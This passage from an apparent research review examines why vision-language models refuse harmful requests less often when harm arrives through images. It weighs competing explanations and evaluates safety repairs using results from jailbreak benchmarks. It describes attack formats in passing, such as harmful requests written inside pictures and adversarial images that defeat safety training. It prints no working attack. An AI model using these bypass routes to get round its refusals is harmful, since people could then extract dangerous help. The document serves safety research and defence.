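In nine of the ten models, silencing neurons found using text alone reduced refusals of harmful pictures by 9 to 33 points. GLM-4.1V refused so few pictures to begin with that its result means little. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than *MMAligner*'s pushes, because silencing shows that these neurons contribute to refusals the model does produce, while a push can force a refusal it would never have produced.

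The neurons don't account for all refusals of pictures, and their effect varies between models. Silencing them lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average refusal rate on directly harmful text from 84.8% to 12.8%, a far larger drop than on harmful pictures. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effect was larger on pictures (32.7 points) than on text (8.0 points). The neurons in that model seem to control mainly the stock phrases it uses to refuse text, because on harmful text requests the number of refusals detected by keyword fell about 11 times as much as the number recognised by GPT-4o.

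The visual neurons are harder to interpret. Silencing them reduced refusals by up to 40 points on pictures like those used in the search, but raised refusals in six of eight models on the new pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond to surface features of the original pictures. The comparison with text neurons is also uneven, because silencing one neuron is a much smaller intervention than silencing 105.

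If pictures trigger refusal partly through the text neurons, a search run on pictures should have found many of the same neurons, but it didn't. The search tests neurons one at a time, and each may contribute too little on pictures to pass alone, even if together they matter a great deal. A count close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has no mechanism for refusing pictures. The search found no visual neurons in Gemma-4-31B, yet the model refused 89.1% of the harmful pictures.

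Li and colleagues argue that refusal of pictures is spread over many more internal directions than refusal of text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the five directions that best separated harmful from harmless text reduced refusals by 5 points, and removing 50 reduced them by 6. For pictures, the drops were 33 and 53 points. The researchers take the small difference between the two text results as a sign that refusal of text is concentrated in a few directions. But a drop of 5 or 6 points leaves most refusals of text unexplained. Removing 50 random directions also reduced refusals of pictures by 25 points, nearly half the 53-point drop, so refusal of pictures may be more fragile as well as more spread out.

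Pictures can trigger refusals in these models without any intervention. Li and colleagues paired harmless questions with unrelated harmful pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 1.1% of the questions with no image, 0.9% with a blank image, 24.8% with a harmful scene and 54.5% with a picture of a written harmful request. These refusals are mistakes, since the questions were harmless, but they show that a picture's content reaches whatever produces refusals, and that written words reach it more easily than scenes.

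Like *MMAligner*, the study searched only finished multimodal models. Six of the ten had a text-only backbone, and finding the same neurons in those backbones would be direct evidence that the original mechanism had survived. The study also tested only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so they represent cases where refusal of text works well.

### Misjudging a request, or recognising it and complying

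A model might answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. *HARC* (2026) found that even in text-only models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), the direction that marks a request as harmful differs from the refusal direction in certain layers. In Llama, they differ most in the late layers. The signal for harm could therefore stay strong while the signal for refusal weakens.

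Wei and colleagues argue that images do this. They object to earlier evidence for misjudging, such as that of Zou and colleagues, because it relied on requests whose harmful part was in the picture. Moving the harmful part into a picture also changes the wording of the request, and some harms, such as fraud, are harder to depict clearly than a bomb.

They therefore kept the harmful words in the text. When they plotted the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless requests from all the harmful ones, and the direction of second greatest variation separated the harmful requests the models refused from those they answered. If the models had mistaken the answered requests for harmless ones, those requests should have appeared among the harmless ones, but they did not.

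This separation may have little to do with harm, though. The harmless examples came from LLaVA's instruction data and the harmful ones from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, so the two groups also differ in wording, format and type of picture. LLaVA-1.5 may even have seen some of the harmless examples in training. The split between refused and answered requests is less affected, since both came from the harmful datasets, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the harm in either group.

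Many harmful replies contain warnings, which seem to be more direct evidence that the models recognised harm, but Wei and colleagues' count of them probably overstates how often this happened. The count uses a list of phrases that includes "illegal" and "unethical" but also "please note that" and "it is important to note", which could appear in advice on almost any subject.

Their interventions don't depend on the phrase list. They took the shift caused by the image and removed the part along the direction from refused to answered requests, wherever that part was a large enough share of the total. On HADES, with images that included the harmful keyword as text, this lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Directions computed from two other sets of harmful requests lowered the rate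 to 13.2% and 13.6%, so the direction was not specific to one dataset.

The same correction also helped when the harm was only in the picture, where models are most likely to misjudge it. Attack success on this version of HADES fell from 66.8% to 9.2% in ShareGPT4V and from 67.7% to 3.6% in InternVL-Chat, but only from 67.0% to 35.3% in LLaVA-1.5. Perhaps LLaVA-1.5 missed the harm in many of the attacks that still succeeded. The large drops in the other two models suggest that they had usually detected something harmful in the picture, unless the correction makes them refuse any request in that format. Their nearly unchanged scores on ordinary visual tests don't rule this out, because those tests look nothing like the attack prompts.

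Both accounts are probably right, but about different requests. When the text names the harm, the evidence suggests that models recognise it but don't refuse. When only a picture shows the harm, models differ in how much they understand, and some of their compliance may come from misreading the picture. Newer models also fail much less often. With explicit harmful text and the same kind of pictures, Wei and colleagues measured attack success on HADES at 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, before any correction.

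However, knowing that a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse isn't enough to identify the cause. An unfamiliar image, a learned habit of answering image prompts, or changed weights could each weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing. Changed weights apparently did so in the audio models that Roh and colleagues tuned.

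## What successful repairs show about the cause

A repair can restore refusals without undoing whatever removed them. For example, a filter that deletes harmful replies before the user sees them would cut the attack success rate to zero, but its success would not show why the model wrote those replies.

Repairs inside the model have the same problem. The threshold model of the compliance habit, in which a model refuses when a request's score s is above τ, can include the other two causes. Suppose that when a harmful request comes with an image, the score falls by f because of forgetting, by u because the input is unfamiliar, and by b because of the habit. A repair that adds c to the score works if

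s − f − u − b + c > τ

Only the sum f + u + b matters here, so a successful repair doesn't show which of the three was large. If the repair adds c to every request with an image, the model will also refuse more of the harmless ones.

To identify the cause, a repair would have to change only one of these three terms. To test for unfamiliar inputs, researchers could move image vectors closer to text without changing the backbone's weights or the training answers, or adding examples of refusal. They would also need to use the original backbone's refusal rate as a target and include harmless requests in the same format as the attacks to check whether the model refuses everything. None of the repairs below meets all these conditions, though some come much closer than others.

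### Bringing images closer to text

Yang and colleagues measured the modality gap in several open models before trying to reduce it. Their measure compares image and text vectors at every layer k:

MIR = log Σₖ FID(image vectors at layer k, text vectors at layer k)

FID, the Fréchet distance, measures how much two sets of vectors differ in their averages and spread. Models with a larger gap by this measure gave more unsafe replies to HADES prompts paired with Google pictures. The correlation was 0.71 when the gap was measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 when it was measured after pretraining, which trained only the connector.

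These correlations are based on very few models. The appendix lists gap values for six, including the researchers' own repaired model. The full and LoRA versions of LLaVA share their pretraining, so the six models have only four different pretraining values. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and neither correlation does. The 13B LLaVA models have smaller gaps than the 7B ones, but they also have a safer backbone, which could produce the same pattern by itself.

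The repair, REGAP, is a better test because it changes the gap deliberately. While the connector learns to caption images, REGAP adds a penalty on distance:

L = L_caption + α · (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

v₁ to v_m are the image vectors entering the backbone, and t₁ to t_n are the vectors for the caption's tokens. The researchers choose α so that the two terms start at a similar size. Instruction tuning then uses neither the penalty nor any safety data.

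The double sum can be rewritten as

‖v̄ − t̄‖² + spread of the image vectors around v̄ + spread of the text vectors around t̄

where v̄ and t̄ are the averages. The backbone is frozen, so the last term is constant. The penalty therefore pulls the image as a whole towards the average of the caption's words and makes its patches more alike. It does not match a patch showing a gun with the word "gun".

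The table gives unsafe rates, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5-7B-LoRA with and without REGAP, and for its backbone on text.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with REGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, Google pictures | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| HADES, adversarial pictures | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
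| MM-SafetyBench, written words | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

Yang and colleagues report a reduction of up to 16.3%, which is the 16.3-point fall in the first row. The average fall is 5.6 points, about 15% of the difference between LLaVA and its backbone. REGAP helped most on HADES, where the text contains the harmful request, and hardly at all on FigStep, where the image contains it. This pattern is consistent with REGAP's penalty making images resemble text in general without linking an image's content to the corresponding words.

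Other results suggest that the gap is only part of the explanation. REGAP reduced LLaVA's gap after fine-tuning from 3.81 to 1.85, well below ShareGPT4V's 2.53, yet ShareGPT4V without the repair had a lower average unsafe rate (39.5%) than the repaired LLaVA. Penalising distance in deeper layers also worked less well than penalising it at the input. The unsafe rate on HADES with Google pictures was 52.0% with the penalty at the input, but about 63% with it in the first three layers or the last one. If refusal fails because images are far from text in the layers that produce refusals, a penalty inside the network should have worked better, unless the connector can't easily learn from the penalty through so many frozen layers.

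MiniGPT-4 improved much more, from 54.4% to 30.1% on HADES. Its backbone normally stays frozen, and if it did here, the connector alone produced the change. But this version was trained on incomplete data and gave no meaningful answers on the other two benchmarks, so it may have understood pictures poorly.

The improvement with REGAP is what we would expect if unfamiliar inputs cause the safety loss. Forgetting doesn't explain it, since LLaVA's backbone went through the same instruction tuning with and without REGAP. The result is also consistent with a compliance habit, because training can more easily tie "answer" to image vectors when they look nothing like text. It's also unclear how much of the displacement REGAP removes. In the same test, CMRM, Liu and colleagues' method for shifting internal vectors back towards text, lowered the average by 5.2 points, and the two together lowered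 it by 9.9. If both had removed the same displacement, combining them should have added little.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to compare each image with a text version of the same content. They collected 20,531 pictures of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model caption them. They asked three multimodal models to describe the toxic content of each picture or caption, and also gave the captions to the language models they were built on. For guns, Qwen-7B-Chat avoided a toxic reply to 86.4% of the captions. Qwen-VL-Chat, which is built on it, did so for 86.9% of the captions but only 5.7% of the pictures. Across all seven subjects, none of the three multimodal models scored more than 3 points below its original language model on the captions.

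As in LLaVA, nearly all the loss of safety was on images. But the test is odd, because describing a cigarette or a glass of beer is hardly dangerous.

Their repair, TGA, compares the image with a caption at every layer j during training. It also puts a related text, retrieved from a large collection, in the prompt as a guide. The added loss is

Σⱼ { −cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log[1 + exp(cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ))] }

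where I, C and R are the average vectors for the image, its caption and the retrieved text. The first part pulls the image towards its caption. The second pushes it to be closer to the caption than the retrieved text is, so that the model can't simply copy the guide.

Averaged over the seven subjects, TGA avoided toxic replies to 21.2% of the pictures, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6 on the same Mistral backbone. The backbone alone avoided toxic replies to 33.8% of captions, so TGA recovered nearly two thirds of that rate without training on any pictures paired with refusals. It scored about the same on ordinary visual tests as a LLaVA model trained on the same data.

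However, TGA changes more than the distance between images and text. Its second training stage updates all the model's weights, and the retrievable texts include 5,000 toxic ones written by Vicuna-13B. A picture of a gun could therefore add a harmful sentence to the prompt and trigger an ordinary text refusal. Retrieved text can't be the whole explanation, because adding it to LLaVA-1.5 at test time made little difference, and TGA was still safer than LLaVA-1.5 when TGA ran without it.

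The out-of-distribution view again predicted the improvement. The compliance habit explains this result less well than it explains REGAP's, because TGA recovered so much safety without adding refusals to the training answers. Defenders of the habit explanation could still argue that closer matching left the model with fewer features for recognising an image prompt. Forgetting explains little here, since these models had lost almost no safety on text.

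### Learned inputs with fixed weights

If a small addition to a model's input restores refusals while its weights stay fixed, the weights must still be able to produce refusals. But the addition may also carry new instructions.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, learned such additions for Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.5. One version places 100 to 300 learned vectors between the image and the text. Another adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the image. The training data had 1,000 examples:

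- 400 harmful pictures with neutral questions, each paired with a refusal
- 400 harmless pictures with similarly worded questions, each paired with the model's original answer
- 200 ordinary picture questions, also paired with the original answers

With the learned vectors, Llama refused 81.9% of harmful image requests, up from 24.8%. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 19.0% to 65.6%, and LLaVA's from 7.7% to 52.0%. The harmful training pictures showed only blood, insulting gestures, guns and pornography, but Llama's refusal rate on privacy also rose, from 34.8% to 92.7%.

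Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that the additions reactivate the safety mechanism learned from text. In Llama, harmful and harmless text requests produce different internal vectors from about layer 9 to layer 20, but harmful and harmless image requests do not. Adding the learned input changed the vectors for harmful image requests more than those for harmless ones in the same layers. This suggests that the text mechanism is active again, but a newly learned refusal mechanism would also have to separate harmful from harmless requests somewhere in the middle of the network. A better test of whether the two mechanisms are the same would be to silence the neurons that produce text refusals while the learned input is in place.

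The paper also reports that the method works best in the model with the strongest text safety. That ranking comes from only three models, and Llama already refused the most image requests beforehand. The gains of 57, 47 and 44 points differ less than the final rates.

There is also direct evidence that training added something new. With the learned vectors, Llama refused 38% of questions about pictures of flowers and fruit when they were worded like the harmful training questions, but only 0.5% of ordinary image questions. Without the 400 contrasting examples in training, it refused 91% of similarly worded harmless questions. Training had evidently made the additions respond to wording as well as harm. They have enough capacity to do so, since the image pattern for Llama alone contains about 3.8 million adjustable numbers.

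Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, made a much smaller addition, four learned vectors. They had noticed that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL sometimes begin a harmful answer and then produce an objection near the end, which they call "delayed safety awareness". To make the objection come earlier, they gave the model a harmful request and an unfinished harmful reply, inserted the four vectors, and trained only those vectors to make a refusal follow. During use, a classifier checks the model's internal state every 16 tokens and inserts the vectors if it detects harm.

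Average attack success on three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 3.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 19.9% to 0.7% for Qwen2-VL. LLaVA's refusal rate on harmless requests rose only from 0.5% to 1.8%. The four vectors contain only about 16,000 numbers in total in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so they probably rely on an ability to refuse that the model already has. However, much of the selectivity in what the model refuses may come from the classifier, which was trained on new examples labelled harmful or harmless.

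By the time the vectors are inserted, the model has started to put the harmful content into words, so it may be refusing its own text rather than the image. That would fit the out-of-distribution view well. But the delay doesn't seem essential against ordinary attacks, since learned vectors placed before the reply reduced LLaVA's average attack success to 3.9%, almost as low as with later insertion. Later insertion mattered for images altered to defeat safety training, where it lowered attack success to 3.6%, compared with 61.8% for vectors placed at the start.

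Both experiments are evidence against complete erasure, as the out-of-distribution and compliance-habit views predicted. Like *MMAligner*'s pushes towards refusal, they don't distinguish between those two views or rule out a weaker form of forgetting, in which training reduced the refusal score without destroying what produces it.

### Further training on refusals

VLGuard, the safety dataset of Zong and colleagues, has about 3,000 question-answer pairs for 2,000 pictures. Each of the 977 harmful pictures has one question, with an answer that explains the harm. Each of the 1,023 harmless pictures has two questions, a harmless one with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal.

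Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples ended its failures on FigStep and cut its attack success rate on harmful written requests with harmless pictures from 87.5% to 0.9%. The repair also covered kinds of harm missing from the data, as training on 500 safety images with no privacy examples still brought the rate on privacy-related pictures to zero.

We would expect this to work under any of the three views, since the training could rebuild a lost behaviour, extend an old one to images or break a habit of answering. But when AdvBench requests demanded an enthusiastic opening, the repaired model answered 13.1% of them, while Vicuna, the original backbone, answered 69.4%. Some of the improvement must therefore be new, and not just a recovery of safety lost in visual training.

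VLGuard also cut the FigStep rate to zero when mixed into LLaVA's original visual training, where it made up only 0.3% of the data. Wang and colleagues' refusals of harmless questions left the rate above 99% even at 2% of the data. If refusing were a habit that depended only on the share of refusals, the larger share should have lowered the rate more. What the model refuses in training seems to matter too, at least when the refusals are mixed with so many ordinary answers.

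Lee, Kim and colleagues tested whether repairs carry over between text and images. They used VLGuard on a model built from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and preference training on one built from Tulu-2, a language model without prior preference training. The first two numeric columns give average attack success rates, and the last gives the share of XSTest's safe questions that each model refused, all in percent.

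| Model and repair | Text attacks | Image attacks | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 model, none | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| VLGuard mixed into visual training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| VLGuard after visual training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Tulu-2 model, none | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Text-only preference training | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Preference training with images | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

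Mixing in VLGuard data almost completely restored safety on image inputs but left most of the safety loss on text, while text-only preference training improved safety on text and barely changed the image results. A single weakened mechanism for both kinds of input should not produce this pattern. The text and image losses in these models probably have partly different causes, or at least need different training to repair. The model in the third row scores best on safety, but it refused nearly three quarters of the safe questions, more than the 68% its backbone had refused.

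Zong and colleagues found the same limit on training with text-only refusals when harmful written requests came with harmless pictures. The training lowered LLaVA's attack success rate only from 87.5% to 85.1%. The model could refuse these requests without finding harm in the picture, so poor image recognition is an unlikely explanation. Like LLaVA's result on FigStep, this counts against simple forgetting and matches what the other two views predicted.

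### Text-only unlearning that carries over

Another kind of text-only training does improve safety on images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained LLaVA's language model to avoid harmful answers as well as to give refusals. With x as a harmful text request, their method minimises

−0.5 · L(harmful answer | x) + L(refusal | x) + KL

L is the usual loss, −log p, so the minus sign on the first term makes the harmful answer less likely. The KL term keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to the original ones. The encoder and connector stayed fixed, and none of the training examples contained an image.

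On Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of attacks that use harmful pictures, the attack success rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.9% to 2.1% for LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions hardly changed in either model.

The forgetting explanation predicted this result most directly, because repairing a shared safety mechanism with text should also repair it for images. But the result could also occur without a shared mechanism, because a multimodal model answers in text whether the request is words or a picture. Unlearning can therefore make harmful answers less likely without improving how the model recognises harmful images. In one example, the trained model began describing how to make the drug-related objects in a picture, then declined to help by the end of the same sentence.

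Chakraborty and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why unlearning might transfer when training on refusals doesn't. They argue that refusal training teaches a particular reply to particular prompts, so once the model has begun a harmful answer to an unfamiliar prompt, it tends to continue. Unlearning also teaches it to turn away from harmful text it has already started to write. This explanation is consistent with the out-of-distribution and compliance-habit views as well as with forgetting.

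The experiment can't confirm the account, because Chakraborty and colleagues didn't train a model on text-only refusals for comparison. They compared text unlearning with training on images, where the results depended heavily on the choice of data. Refusal training on FigStep left the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces attacks at 61.1%, while the same kind of training on the more varied JailbreakV lowered it to 7.9%, almost as low as text unlearning did. They also didn't test harmless requests in the format of the attacks.

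Xu and colleagues later compared TGA with what they describe as text unlearning and found TGA safer on all seven subjects. But they label it "Unlearn-FigS", which is Chakraborty and colleagues' name for unlearning on FigStep's images. That image-based version had left the Jailbreak in Pieces rate at 28.5% in LLaVA-1.5, so the comparison probably doesn't show how well text unlearning carries over.

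### Putting the original weights back

Returning some of the backbone's weights to their original values would test forgetting more directly than any further training, because it adds no new examples. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after visual training, a researcher could use

θ = θ₁ + λ(θ₀ − θ₁)

and raise λ from 0 towards 1 while keeping the connector fixed. If refusals of text and image requests recovered together while the model still understood pictures, general forgetting would be a good explanation. Recovery on images alone would point to a compliance habit stored in the changed weights. If only text recovered, unfamiliar inputs would be the better explanation.

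Nobody appears to have run this test on a multimodal model, but results from text-only models are encouraging. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) selects a small set of weights that are important to safety and resets them to their values before fine-tuning. It does this gradually and reverses steps that hurt performance on the new task. The method recovered the lost safety without hurting that performance, so changes to relatively few weights can account for much of the damage. However, choosing weights for their effect on safety may make the model more likely to refuse in general.

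Two other studies suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the original safety mechanism in place. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) mapped how the loss of Llama-3 8B Instruct varies as its weights move in selected directions. Fine-tuning changed this map by 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for general data. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) restores safety without further training by writing a refusal direction from the original model into the fine-tuned weights. This worked across several fine-tuned versions, so their later layers could evidently still use that direction.

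However, merging can add behaviour that the original model never had, rather than restore what it lost. *SafeMERGE* (2025), for example, repairs text models by merging their damaged layers with those of a separate model trained on safety data.

The merging experiment by Lee, Kim and colleagues has the same limitation. They combined two multimodal versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trained further on VLGuard and the other on ordinary conversations about images:

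θ = 0.4 · θ_VLGuard + 0.6 · θ_conversation

The merged model was about as safe as the VLGuard version on both text and images, and kept most of the conversational version's visual ability. But the two models that were merged had both already been through visual training, and neither supplied the original backbone's weights. The merged model's safety could have come entirely from VLGuard.
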